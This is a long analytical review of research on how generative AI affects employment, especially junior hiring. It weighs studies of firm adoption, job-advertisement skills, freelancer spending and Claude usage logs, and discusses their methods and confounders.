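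The two explanations may also work together. David Deming argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the shift to home working made it harder to train beginners and also moved office work into shared documents, tickets and message threads, which AI systems can read. The junior share of new hires in Lambert and Schindler's four countries was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT was released. But Deming notes that remote work has settled at about a quarter of US workdays. Firms may still be adjusting to it, but a stable amount of remote work doesn't explain well why the gap grew from 15 to 19 percent in one year.

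### Trends that began before ChatGPT

Employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI was not on parallel trends before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, many workers in exposed occupations could keep their jobs by working from home, while restaurants and shops laid people off. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had gained about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, compared with 2018–2019. It has since lost about 30 points relative to that group.

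Brynjolfsson and colleagues split that loss at November 2022, when the exposed occupations were back at roughly their pre-pandemic position. They attribute the first 13 points to the end of the pandemic boom. The exposed occupations then lost another 17 points, which a return to normal should not have caused.

The exposed occupations were losing ground slightly faster before ChatGPT's release than after it. The decline was 13 points in the 29 months before (5.4 points a year) and 17 points in the 43 months after (4.7 points a year). A slow shift away from young office workers that started in 2020 would have produced a similar decline, though one cause may have ended as another began.

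In Tucker's records, hiring of young workers into exposed industries fell abruptly when ChatGPT appeared, compared with hiring of older workers in the same industries. But Tucker also found some evidence that trends had changed earlier, around the start of the pandemic. The immediate fall is also hard to attribute to AI, because hardly any firm could have replaced its junior staff within weeks. Employers may have held back on hiring because they expected AI to improve, or something else may have affected young workers in the same months.

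### Is education a rival explanation or part of AI's effect?

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare only occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap falls from 17.9 points to 9.1. When they also hold interest rates and remote work constant, it is 8.0 points and no longer statistically significant. The range of uncertainty around that estimate runs from a loss of 19 points to a gain of 3, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with the whole original gap.

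The estimate is imprecise because more exposed occupations also tend to employ more graduates. In the least exposed fifth, at most 35 percent of workers in any occupation have a degree. A comparison at equal levels of education must therefore either leave out most of the highly exposed graduate jobs or rely on assumptions about unexposed graduate jobs, which hardly exist.

How to interpret the smaller number depends on why education matters. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, and employers may have found recent graduates less well prepared. If so, employers would have hired fewer recent graduates for every kind of graduate job, whether or not AI could do it. In that case education is a confounder, because it affects employment and happens to be correlated with AI exposure, and 9.1 is the better estimate.

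But generative AI may be best at what a degree teaches. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, learned from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, learned through practice. If AI substitutes for codified knowledge, a high share of graduates in a job is a sign that AI can do much of the work, and controlling for that share removes part of AI's effect. The estimate of 17.9 would then be closer to the truth. AI could not have changed the college shares the economists use, which date from 2017, so education isn't quite the possible "channel" for AI that they describe. On this view, the college share works more like a second exposure score, capturing something the first one misses.

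Their attempt to measure codified knowledge directly doesn't settle the question. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that depend more on such knowledge, but the link was no longer significant after they controlled for the share of college-educated workers. This is unsurprising because their measure relies heavily on how much schooling a job requires.

In occupations where over 70 percent of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, and exposure to AI made little difference. This looks like a problem for graduates in general, or else the exposure scores rank graduate jobs poorly. Where under 30 percent have degrees, the least exposed occupations grew and the most exposed shrank, and the difference extended to workers up to age 30. A shortage of well-prepared graduates can't explain that, so education probably accounts for only some of the gap.

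### Exposure is not use

Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Tucker, and Atkinson and Yamco all sort occupations or industries by AI exposure, but they do not observe which firms use AI. A bank that has automated its back office and one that has banned chatbots count as equally exposed if they employ people in the same occupations. ADP removes firms' names from its data, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not match its clients with any record of AI adoption.

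The closest they came was to group US states by their residents' use of Claude, relative to the size of the workforce. In the states with the heaviest use, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19 percent, and the fall was smallest in the states with the lightest use. This is the pattern one would expect if AI were responsible, but the other explanations predict much the same pattern, because states where many people use Claude probably also have more technology companies and more remote work.

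Iscenko and Curto Millet point instead to Danish research by Humlum and Vestergaard, who had data on which workplaces had adopted AI. Young workers' employment fell in Denmark as well, but adoption did not explain the decline.

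## Do firms that adopt generative AI employ fewer people than firms that do not?

Most studies that compare firms using generative AI with other firms find little difference in total employment, but their results differ for junior staff. One finds that adopters cut junior jobs by about 9 percent, another that the heaviest users increased them by 12 percent, and a third that adoption made no difference.

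These studies are based on data about which firms use AI, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the 19 percent gap by comparing occupations. But researchers detect adoption in different ways, so the studies cover very different firms.

### Adopters identified by job advertisements

Hosseini and Lichtinger counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for a "GenAI integrator" to build AI into its work. They searched 199 million US job advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "LLM" and found about 603,000 that contained them. They then used a language model to pick out the 132,000 that described an integrator role. An advertisement for a developer to integrate AI models into a company's systems counted, but one for a customer-service job at an AI company did not. By this measure, 10,433 of about 281,000 firms were adopters.

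The advertisements do seem to identify firms where people work with AI. Between early 2021 and late 2024, the share of descriptions employees give of their jobs on LinkedIn that mention AI rose by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and 0.7 points at other firms.

The employment data come from online résumés collected by Revelio Labs, a company that sells workforce data. Revelio assigns each job one of seven seniority levels, and Hosseini and Lichtinger call the lowest two junior and the rest senior. From 2015 to the end of 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at adopters as at other firms. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 percent lower relative to other firms. Senior employment had grown faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so.

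### Why firms might need fewer of the people AI helps most

In most experiments, AI raises the productivity of inexperienced workers more than that of experienced ones. Hosseini and Lichtinger use a model to explain why adopters would still hire fewer juniors. In the model, a firm's tasks range from simple to complex. Juniors do the tasks below some level of complexity and seniors do the rest.

A hypothetical firm has ten tasks, with one person on each. Juniors do the six simplest and seniors do the other four. AI automates the two simplest, so the firm needs four juniors. AI also makes juniors 25 percent faster at their remaining tasks. If the firm still needs the same amount of each task done, it now needs only 3.2 juniors (4 ÷ 1.25). Junior employment falls by 47 percent and senior employment does not change.

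AI may also offset some of the loss of junior jobs by enabling a junior to take over one of the seniors' tasks. If that task occupies one junior full time, the firm ends up with 4.2 juniors and three seniors, so junior employment falls by 30 percent and senior employment by 25 percent. AI therefore reduces junior employment much more than senior employment only if few tasks move from seniors to juniors.

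The result also depends on how easily the firm can use more of one task in place of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written s below. For a task that juniors keep, the labor the firm needs changes by the factor

(P₁/P₀)^s × (1 + d)^(s−1),

where d is the juniors' gain in speed and P₁/P₀ is the firm's cost per unit of output with AI, relative to its cost before. In the example s is 0 and d is 0.25, which gives 0.8. If s were 2 and costs fell by 5 percent, the factor would be 0.95² × 1.25, or about 1.13, and the firm would want more junior labor in those tasks.

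The model holds the firm's total output fixed, so it leaves out the extra sales that lower prices can bring. It can explain why a firm's mix of staff would shift toward seniors but not whether the firm would grow or shrink.

Hosseini and Lichtinger tested the model on 355,000 job advertisements from 1,000 firms, using a language model to list the tasks in each one. At adopters, tasks more exposed to AI became rarer in advertisements for junior jobs after ChatGPT's release. For each standard deviation of exposure, a task's frequency fell by about 4 percent relative to the change at other firms, roughly the difference between appearing in 20 percent and 19.2 percent of advertisements. Advertisements for senior jobs showed no such fall. Senior tasks also did not move into junior advertisements, so the one force that could have protected juniors seems to be weak. The fall in exposed tasks is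 only marginally significant, so it is modest support for substitution.

### Comparing juniors with seniors at the same firm

A firm that adopts AI may also lose a big customer or change its strategy, which would affect its hiring regardless of AI. To remove such influences, Hosseini and Lichtinger used a triple difference, which compares juniors with seniors at the same firm and then compares that gap between adopters and other firms.

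| | Change in junior jobs | Change in senior jobs | Junior minus senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | −4% | +8% | −12 points |
| Other firms | +2% | +5% | −3 points |
| Difference | −6 points | +3 points | −9 points |

An ordinary difference-in-differences on junior jobs gives −6 points, and the triple difference gives −9. If lost customers had cut both kinds of job at adopters by another 5 points, the first estimate would have changed to −11, but the triple difference would still be −9. In simplified form, the regression is:

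log(employment) = firm's effect that quarter + industry's effect on that seniority level that quarter + b × (1 for juniors at adopters, 0 otherwise)

The first term controls for anything that affected the whole firm, and the second controls for anything that hurt juniors across an industry, such as the end of a hiring boom. The remaining effect, b, was close to zero in most quarters from 2018 to 2022, then fell to about −9 percent within six quarters. The simpler comparison shows that junior jobs at adopters fell relative to those elsewhere, so the negative triple difference does not come only from growth in senior jobs.

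The decline was also largest in occupations highly exposed to AI, where the technology should matter most. Between late 2022 and early 2025, junior employment in these occupations at adopting firms fell by about 7 percent relative to low-exposure occupations, again compared with other firms. Senior employment in exposed occupations kept rising. Among juniors, employment fell more for graduates of mid-tier universities than for graduates of the most or least prestigious ones.

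After 2022, adopters hired about four fewer juniors per quarter than expected, and about one fewer left. Adopters made about 30 hires a quarter, roughly half of them junior, so junior hiring probably fell by around 25 percent. Hosseini and Lichtinger report a fall of 80 percent, but they divide by an average of 5.06 junior hires that evidently covers all firms, most of them small non-adopters. The lower estimate fits the employment figures better. A net loss of three juniors a quarter comes to about 18 people in six quarters, or 8 percent of the roughly 225 juniors at an average adopter.

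### Could something else have hit the adopters?

The triple difference cannot remove a shock that hurt juniors in particular, and did so more at adopters than at other firms in the same industry. The industries are broad enough for this to matter. The information sector, which accounts for 24 percent of adopters, includes both software startups and telephone companies. If software firms adopted AI and also stopped training beginners when borrowing became more expensive, while telephone companies did neither, the estimated effect of AI would wrongly include the resulting drop in junior employment.

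Hosseini and Lichtinger give two reasons to doubt that over-hiring in 2021 or higher interest rates explain the fall in junior employment at adopters. Firms that over-hired should show a bulge in junior employment before the fall, and adopters don't. Adopters also didn't cut junior staff more than other firms after unexpected interest rate increases between 2015 and 2021. The interest rate test is weaker than it looks, because the Federal Reserve's rate never exceeded 2.5 percent in those years. Firms that can absorb a small unexpected increase may still cut junior staff when rates pass 5 percent.

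The timing of adoption is also a problem, because the main comparison treats a firm as an adopter in every year, even if its first AI advertisement appeared in 2025. Before 2023, only about 30 firms a month placed their first AI advertisement, so roughly 5 percent of the eventual adopters had placed one when junior employment began to fall.

To deal with this, they also lined up firms by the date of each firm's first advertisement. Junior employment showed no unusual trend in the two years before that date, began to fall about two quarters after it and was 8 percent lower after two years. A general downturn would be unlikely to match the dates of each firm's first advertisement, so this is their best evidence that adoption matters. But it makes the drop in early 2023 harder to explain, because if junior jobs fall only after a firm advertises, firms that had not yet advertised should not have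 pulled down the average. Some of these firms may have used AI before they advertised, or cut hiring because they expected to use it.

### Adopters identified by spending

In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) used firms' payments to AI vendors to identify which ones had adopted AI. The payment records come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses. The economists counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 on AI in each of three consecutive months, which excludes an employee's one-off experiment. They linked these payments to Revelio's résumé data for 21,559 US firms from January 2021 to February 2026.

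They then sorted adopters by their AI spending per employee in the first three months. The top third, the heavy spenders, paid an average of $33.67 per employee per month, while the light spenders paid $2.78, enough to buy a $20 subscription for one employee in seven.

Firms that adopted AI were growing faster than other firms well before they adopted it. Kharazian and colleagues therefore compared each adopter with firms that had not yet adopted AI but later did so at a similar level of spending. Over the first two years, headcount at firms that spent heavily on AI was on average 10.2 percent higher than at the comparison firms, and entry-level headcount was 12 percent higher. Engineering, sales, administration and customer service all grew. Light spenders showed no significant change in total or entry-level headcount.

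These results contradict the idea that firms that use AI intensively must need fewer beginners. It is less clear that AI caused the growth. The estimated gain rises from 2 percent after three months to about 21 percent after a year and 57 percent after two years, though few firms have been adopters for that long. The average heavy spender had 27 employees, so its AI bill started at around $900 a month. A 57 percent gain would mean about 15 more employees, and it is hard to believe that spending this amount on AI led a firm to hire that many. A startup that has just raised money or found a popular product will buy AI tools and hire staff at the same time. Among adopters, 34 percent had venture capital backing, compared with 9.5 percent of firms that never adopted.

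Comparing early with later adopters removes only some of this problem. In 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption, heavy spenders' headcount already differed significantly from the comparison firms'. Chance alone would usually produce one such month or none. The growth was also statistically significant in only one group of industries, information, where headcount rose 13.4 percent. That group showed no such differences before adoption, but a new product can also make a small firm in these industries grow very quickly.

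Kharazian and Stevens work for Ramp and Simon works for Revelio, the companies that supplied the data. They do publish the tests that weaken their case. But they also advise young people to choose the employer that uses AI when two are otherwise similar, and that advice goes well beyond what the tests can support.

A firm's payroll can also grow while the firm replaces freelancers, who are not on the payroll, with AI. Kharazian and colleagues cite an earlier study by Stevens, also using Ramp data, in which firms that had relied on online freelancers spent less on them and more on AI after ChatGPT's release. For each dollar less they spent on freelancers, they spent about three cents more on AI.

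### Adoption reported by Danish employees

Denmark has better employment data than either American study used, because its tax records show every employee's earnings, hours and occupation each month. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links these records to surveys of people in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants, office clerks and teachers. The latest survey, in late 2024, had 25,000 respondents at 7,000 workplaces.

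About 43 percent of employers encouraged staff to use chatbots, according to their employees, and only 6 percent banned them. In workplaces with no encouragement, company chatbot or training, 41 percent of workers had used a chatbot for work and 7 percent used one daily, compared with 93 and 28 percent in workplaces with all three.

Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces that encouraged employees to use chatbots with those that didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Through December 2024, total hours worked changed by about the same amount in both groups, and the estimates rule out an effect larger than 2 percent. They found no sign that workplaces encouraging chatbot use replaced existing staff with new people. Individual workers who used chatbots earned 4 to 9 percent more than similar non-users, but the whole gap existed before ChatGPT. Any average effect on earnings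 or hours since then is below 2 percent.

Young people's share of jobs fell in several of these occupations in Denmark, as in the United States. But it moved in the same way whether or not the employer encouraged AI use, and the estimates rule out a difference of more than 0.33 percentage points. Even if every workplace that encouraged AI had the largest loss the estimates allow, chatbots would explain only 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of the fall in young workers' overall share, which was about 0.6 points from a share of roughly 8 percent. At least three-quarters of the fall must therefore have some cause other than the difference between employers that encouraged AI and those that did not.

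Eighty-five percent of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks in their job, which would explain how chatbots can save time without reducing hours. Some of these tasks were new. About 8 percent of users had taken on new tasks because of chatbots where employers did not promote chatbot use, and about 17 percent where employers did. Roughly 42 percent of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content or ideas with AI, and 35 percent involved checking AI's output or whether it was used properly. For example, teachers, even some who have never used a chatbot, now spend time detecting AI-written homework.

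The records do show that by December 2024, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation since ChatGPT's release, especially IT support and office work. AI may help people do unfamiliar jobs, or people in unfamiliar jobs may turn to AI for help. This difference also shows that the data can detect a moderate effect, which makes the finding of no effect on employment more convincing.

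One weakness is that Humlum and Vestergaard chose the workplaces in 2024 from those that still employed people in the 11 occupations, so the sample could not include any workplace where the employer had already eliminated all such jobs.

### Larger companies and European firms

Studies of total employment at larger companies give less dramatic results. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, used transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, from 13,331 listed firms worldwide. They counted a firm as an adopter once a language model had found evidence of AI use in its calls for two consecutive quarters. They matched 1,296 adopters with firms in the same sector that had similar size, finances and growth but never met this criterion.

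Since late 2022, employment at adopters has grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than at the matched firms, with an uncertainty range of 0.1 to 1.3 points. Their revenue per employee grew about 1.6 points faster, though that difference could be due to chance. Rice and Guerrini conclude that AI began to replace labor after ChatGPT's release. The slower growth is consistent with this, but adopters' employment was already growing an estimated 0.3 points more slowly in earlier years, and the two estimates are too imprecise to show that the gap changed. Executives who are cutting costs anyway may also have more reason to tell investors about AI, which could explain some of the slower growth.

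Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, found no loss of jobs at European firms that adopted AI. They used survey and financial data on more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States, and estimated that adoption raises labor productivity by 4 percent, with the gains concentrated in medium and large firms.

Successful firms adopt more AI, so Aldasoro and colleagues predicted each European firm's adoption from the adoption rate of similar American firms. A good year at a firm in Lyon cannot have caused its American counterparts to buy AI. But if an industry is booming on both continents, American adoption and European employment may rise together for reasons unrelated to AI, which would hide any job losses it caused. Rice and Guerrini group this study with earlier work on AI that found firms expanding, so it may be weak evidence about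 generative AI in particular.

### How far can the differences be explained?

| | Evidence of adoption | Average adopter | Compared with | Data end | Junior jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Advertisement for an AI integrator | 546 staff | Firms with no such advertisement | March 2025 | −9% after six quarters | No break for seniors |
| Kharazian and colleagues, heavy spenders | AI purchases | 27 staff | Later heavy spenders | February 2026 | +12% | +10% |
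| Kharazian and colleagues, light spenders | AI purchases | 193 staff | Later light spenders | February 2026 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Employees say the employer encourages chatbots | Danish workplaces | Workplaces without encouragement | December 2024 | No change in young workers' share | Within 2% of zero |
| Rice and Guerrini | Executives describe AI use | Listed firms | Matched listed firms | December 2025 | Not measured | 0.7 points a year slower growth |

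The results for total employment conflict less than they seem to. Growth that is 0.7 percentage points a year slower leaves employment about 1.4 percent lower after two years, an effect that Humlum and Vestergaard cannot rule out. The heavy spenders are the exception, but they had only about 44,000 employees before they adopted AI, compared with about 768,000 at the light spenders. Weighting Kharazian and colleagues' two estimates by these employee counts gives an average effect on headcount of almost exactly zero.

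The disagreement about junior jobs is harder to explain. Both American studies define junior jobs as the two lowest seniority levels in Revelio's data, so their disagreement can't come from the definition.

Firm size explains part of the difference between the results. Light spenders are closer in size to Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters than heavy spenders are, and the entry-level share of staff fell by half a percentage point at light spenders but rose by 1.1 points at heavy spenders. The estimates for light spenders are also closer to Hosseini and Lichtinger's than the table suggests, because the spending study averages over the first two years after adoption. If junior employment starts to fall after two quarters and declines steadily to −8 percent after eight, its average over those two years is only about −3 percent. The estimate for light spenders is −1.7 percent, with a margin of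 error from −5 to +2, so the two results are compatible.

No such adjustment works for the heavy spenders, whose entry-level employment rose by somewhere between 6 and 19 percent. Bonin and colleagues' Danish results show that small adopters do not always hire more. The heavy spenders may differ because so many of them are young technology companies, which would have needed more people anyway.

**The comparison group** does not explain why the two studies differ. Hosseini and Lichtinger, who found junior losses, compare adopters mostly with firms that never adopted. When Kharazian and colleagues also compared adopters with such firms, entry-level employment was about 4 percent higher at light spenders and 12 percent higher at heavy ones. The 4 percent figure is weak evidence of AI's effect because light spenders were already outgrowing those firms, but this comparison widens the gap between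 the two studies.

**The adoption measure** probably matters more. Advertising for an AI integrator suggests that a firm plans to change how it works, which buying a few chatbot subscriptions does not. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job advertisements are a good guide to which firms use chatbots, since a firm can buy one without hiring a specialist. To test this, Hosseini and Lichtinger also counted firms whose employees described doing AI integration work. That raised the number of adopters from 10,433 to 38,441 but hardly changed the result. So the firms that advertised do not seem to be unusual among firms doing AI integration, although firms whose staff only use a chatbot are still in the comparison group.

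In Denmark this problem is larger, because both groups use AI. Daily use was 7 percent at workplaces with no initiatives and 18 percent at those that only encouraged it. Suppose a workplace where everyone used a chatbot daily needed 20 percent fewer young workers, and the effect were proportional to use. The 11-point difference in use would then reduce young workers' jobs by only 2.2 percent. The Danish estimates can rule out only falls of about 4 percent or more (a third of a point from a share of 8 percent), so they could not detect one this small. They are good evidence that encouraging chatbots did not eliminate many jobs by the end of 2024, but weaker evidence about firms that rebuild their work around AI.

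Selection biases the American studies in opposite directions. Technology firms that were cutting back after 2022 would make AI look worse for junior workers than it is, and startups with fresh funding would make it look better. Danish employers who encourage chatbots differ much less from those who don't than American adopters and non-adopters do. Employers' size, age, productivity and other observable traits explain only 1.3 percent of the variation in encouragement within an occupation. The Danish comparison is therefore the fairest of the three, though it tests the mildest form of adoption.

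Anticipation and spillovers could bias all of these comparisons. If employers hold back on hiring because they expect AI to improve, non-adopters may do so as much as adopters, and the comparison will show no difference. If adopters take staff or customers from rivals, the comparison will show growth even though jobs have only moved between firms, which is the missing intercept again. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such transfers must be small in Denmark, since adopters' own employment did not change and the 11 occupations they studied kept a steady 20 percent of the country's hours. This is a reasonable argument about competition between firms, but it doesn't rule out that adopters and non-adopters both froze hiring of young people. A study of Swedish employers by Lodefalk and co-authors, which Hosseini and Lichtinger cite, is consistent with such a freeze. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds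 in highly exposed occupations fell 5.5 percent relative to other occupations at the same employers, but the study compared occupations by their exposure to AI, not employers by whether they used it.

Two results still lack a good explanation. Junior employment at future adopters fell in early 2023, before most of them had advertised for anyone to work on AI. Entry-level jobs rose at heavy spenders, yet the same résumé data show a fall at firms advertising for AI staff. Researchers could investigate the second result by checking which of Ramp's heavy spenders also placed such advertisements, and whether their junior employment rose or fell. Revelio already has both the résumés and the advertisements.

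## Which tasks are employers handing to AI?

Headcounts don't show which tasks AI has taken over, because two firms can cut the same number of junior jobs after handing AI quite different work. To identify the tasks, researchers have used the skills listed in job advertisements, companies' payments to freelancers, and logs of what people ask an AI system to do. The logs point most clearly to coding, customer service and routine office work. The advertisements suggest that some employers also want fewer people to plan and coordinate work, but that evidence is weaker than its headline numbers make it appear.

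### From an advertisement to a list of skills

Lightcast, a labor-data company, supplies the job advertisements for most of this research. It collects them from job boards and company websites, removes repeats within a 60-day window, and matches the wording against a list of more than 33,000 skills (Koll, Li and Tavares, *New Skills, Higher Pay?*, 2026). An advertisement for a product manager might be tagged with the skills "product management", "engineering design processes" and "prioritization".

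Researchers then have to decide what kind of work each skill represents. *Skill Deprioritization* (2026), a study in *Management Science*, looks at skills for organizing other people's work. The researchers used topic-modeling software to narrow the list to 1,765 candidates, which they labeled by hand. Three copies of the language model GPT-4o then labeled the full list, and the researchers checked by hand every skill that at least two copies had picked. The final set had 657 skills in ten categories.

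### The skills that firms stopped requesting

The study compares 966 listed US companies in industries highly exposed to language models with 854 in less exposed industries, over the 12 months before and after ChatGPT's release. For each company and month, the authors counted the job advertisements that asked for each kind of skill. Advertisements asking for "task division", which means breaking work into parts and scheduling them, fell 23 percent at the highly exposed companies relative to the less exposed ones. This percentage is converted from the coefficient of −0.261 in a logarithmic regression (e^(−0.261) − 1 ≈ −0.23). The ranges in the table come from the study's standard errors.

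| Skill category | Example | Change in advertisements | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring staff | Performance review | −23% | −34 to −11 |
| Task division | Scheduling | −23% | −32 to −12 |
| Written communication | Report writing | −21% | −33 to −8 |
| Coordination | Stakeholder coordination | −21% | −33 to −7 |
| Conflict resolution | De-escalation | −20% | −38 to +3 |
| Operational problems | Root-cause correction | −19% | −30 to −6 |
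| Live communication | Professional speaking | −18% | −31 to −3 |
| Incentives | Compensation strategy | −14% | −30 to +6 |
| Assigning resources | Resource allocation | −9% | −23 to +7 |
| Staffing | Workforce planning | +18% | −37 to +118 |

Advertisements asking for conflict resolution fell by about as much as those asking for skills that AI can replace, and the estimate for conflict resolution misses statistical significance only because it is less precise. The results therefore don't clearly support the authors' conclusion that firms selectively dropped replaceable skills and kept those that need human judgment, such as conflict resolution.

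The number of advertisements mentioning most of the categories fell by about a fifth, but a general cut in hiring would produce the same result. If a company goes from 1,000 advertisements to 800 and a tenth of them always mention scheduling, the number that mention it falls from 100 to 80, although the company values scheduling as much as before. The authors therefore controlled for each company's total advertisements. They report that the falls in coordination and task division remained, and they name no others. Those two falls are the best evidence that companies changed what they were looking for.

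The results mostly held when the authors left out information and professional services firms, so a slump in technology hiring can't be the whole explanation. But finance companies stayed in the sample, and they may have cut hiring because of interest rates.

Advertisements asking for task division also fell surprisingly early, by 23 percent in the first three months after ChatGPT's release, and fell no further after GPT-4 appeared in March 2023. The authors interpret such early falls as reflecting what managers expected AI to do rather than work it had already taken over. The fall in advertisements asking for monitoring grew from about 15 to 25 percent after GPT-4's release. They attribute this to the better model, though a worsening hiring slump would produce a similar pattern.

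### The skills that firms added

Koll and colleagues defined a skill as new if less than 1 percent of the 2010–2024 advertisements listing it appeared in 2010 and 2011. By 2024, about one advertisement in ten listed at least one new skill. The rise from near zero is partly a result of the definition, which excludes skills that were already common in 2010. The kinds of new skill are more informative, and they differed by occupation. Advertisements for managers added data-analysis and cloud-computing tools such as Tableau and Amazon Web Services. Those for elementary occupations added specialized certificates and basic software such as Google Drive, but rarely mentioned AI skills.

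Employers might also now expect beginners to have skills they once required only of senior staff. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign of this at firms that adopted generative AI, where senior tasks did not move into advertisements for junior jobs. Anthropic's own hiring gives the idea some support. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that hiring managers there increasingly stress autonomy and judgment over technical expertise. But junior positions also make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before, so the average opening would call for more judgment even if the company expected nothing new of beginners.

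Wilmers and colleagues also describe employees taking on "meta-work", such as monitoring the AI agents that now do much of the company's work. Employers could therefore need fewer people to monitor staff and more to monitor software. A skills list that labels both as "monitoring" would not show this change.

### Do adopters advertise fewer jobs?

In *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, Federal Reserve economists Liu and Webber (2026) count all job advertisements instead of particular skills. They follow about a million firms from September 2023 to November 2025 and measure AI adoption by the share of a firm's advertisements that ask for experience with AI or machine learning. They compare each firm with itself over time, after removing changes common to all firms in a given month.

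A firm whose share of AI advertisements rose posted slightly more advertisements a month later. The coefficient of 0.082 corresponds to going from no AI advertisements to only AI advertisements. At the average share of 1.6 percent, the implied increase is about 0.13 percent (0.082 × 1.6). Even this small difference had disappeared after 12 months. Liu and Webber treat the result as zero and don't claim that it is causal. An expanding firm will probably advertise for AI staff and other staff in the same months.

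They also compared 72 industries by their rates of AI use in the Census Bureau's survey and again found no fall in advertisements. This test is much less precise. At the average adoption rate of 10 percent, the result is consistent with anything from a 4 percent fall in advertisements six months later to a 3 percent rise. Audoly, Guerin and Topa (2026), in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?*, compared occupations instead and also found little sign that AI caused advertisements to fall more in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release.

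These findings are hard to reconcile with a fall of a fifth at exposed companies, but both could be true. The *Management Science* data end in November 2023, and Liu and Webber's begin in September 2023, so Liu and Webber's baseline would already include a drop in early 2023. A company can also replace an advertisement for a coordinator with one for an engineer, which leaves its total number of advertisements unchanged. Liu and Webber say that if AI has hurt some occupations badly, firms must have moved their hiring to others.

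All of these studies rely on job advertisements, which is a weakness because not every advertisement leads to a hire. AI may make this worse, because a manager who can produce an advertisement in a minute has less reason to be sure that the firm needs someone. The number of advertisements could then hold steady while hiring falls. If managers let a chatbot draft the advertisements, the listed skills may also change even when the job has not.

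### Payments to freelancers

Payments are better evidence than advertisements because they show what firms bought or stopped buying. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses Ramp's records of companies' payments to seven online freelance marketplaces, including Upwork and Fiverr, and to OpenAI and Anthropic. The sample consists of companies that were buying freelance work in the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

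More than half of the companies that bought freelance work in the second quarter of 2022 bought none in the same quarter of 2025. The freelance marketplaces' share of all spending fell from 0.66 percent in late 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the two AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85 percent. The AI companies' share grew by more than five times as much as the marketplaces' share shrank, so most of the AI spending must have paid for something other than replacing these freelancers.

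To estimate how much AI spending replaced freelancers, Stevens ranked companies by the share of their spending that went to freelancers in the second quarter of 2022, then compared the heaviest users of freelancers with the lightest, before and after ChatGPT. By late 2025, the heaviest users had cut the freelance share of their spending by 15 percentage points more than the lightest users had, and had raised the AI share by 0.8 points more. The estimate of three cents of AI spending per dollar cut from freelancers is the ratio of these two changes.

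That figure is rough, since dividing 0.8 by 15 gives five cents, and the group with the second-heaviest freelance use gives 30 cents. Stevens thinks the true amount is between 3 and 30 cents, but also describes the lower figure as a 20- to 25-fold cost saving.

The saving would be that large only if the AI subscription bought the same work at the same quality, and the payment records can't show whether it did. Suppose a company used to pay a freelancer $1,000 for a set of product descriptions. It now pays $30 for AI, and an employee spends eight hours at $50 an hour writing instructions and fixing mistakes. The work now costs $430, or 43 cents for each dollar the company used to pay the freelancer. If only 80 percent of the descriptions are usable, a full set costs about 54 cents per dollar. Stevens's ratio would still be three cents, because it leaves out employees' time. Stevens acknowledges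 that the data also leave out the cost of running models and of hiring engineers to maintain them.

The company might also have stopped needing the work. A company that spent 15 percent of its budget on a new website in spring 2022 would rank among the heaviest freelance users, then cut back once the site was finished. If its programmers later bought AI subscriptions worth 0.8 percent of the budget, it would match Stevens's averages exactly, even though AI had replaced no one. Freelance spending among the heaviest users was already higher in late 2021 than in early 2022, so part of the decline may have begun before ChatGPT.

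The records also identify the marketplace but not the task. Demand for writing and translation fell steeply on freelance platforms, which suggests that some of the missing work was of those kinds. Together, the records and the platform data make substitution likely, but they don't establish its price.

### What the logs of Claude record

The Anthropic Economic Index comes closest to recording tasks directly. Anthropic samples conversations with Claude, matches each one to a task in the O*NET database, and sorts it into one of five types of interaction. Two types count as automating. In "directive" use, a person hands over a whole task, such as translating a document. In a "feedback loop", the person mostly reacts to results, for example by asking for a more casual email. The other three count as augmenting: working through a task with Claude, having Claude check work the person has done,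 and using Claude to learn.

Anthropic (2026) reports that 56 percent of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat site, were augmenting in January 2025 and 41 percent were automating. By August 2025 automating use led narrowly, 49 percent to 47, but in November augmenting use led again, 52 percent to 45. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that 53 percent were augmenting in February 2026.

Automation has not risen steadily on the chat site, partly because coding has been moving elsewhere. Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026) reports that programmers have shifted work from the chat site to tools such as Claude Code, which carries out long programming jobs with little supervision. If 60 of every 100 conversations on the chat site are augmenting and 40 are automating, and 20 of the automating ones move to Claude Code, the site's augmenting share rises from 60 to 75 percent even though nobody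 has changed how they work.

In the latest release, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) rated how much each conversation left to Claude's judgment on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more in Claude Code when they did the same tasks. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork but a single prompt in Claude Code.

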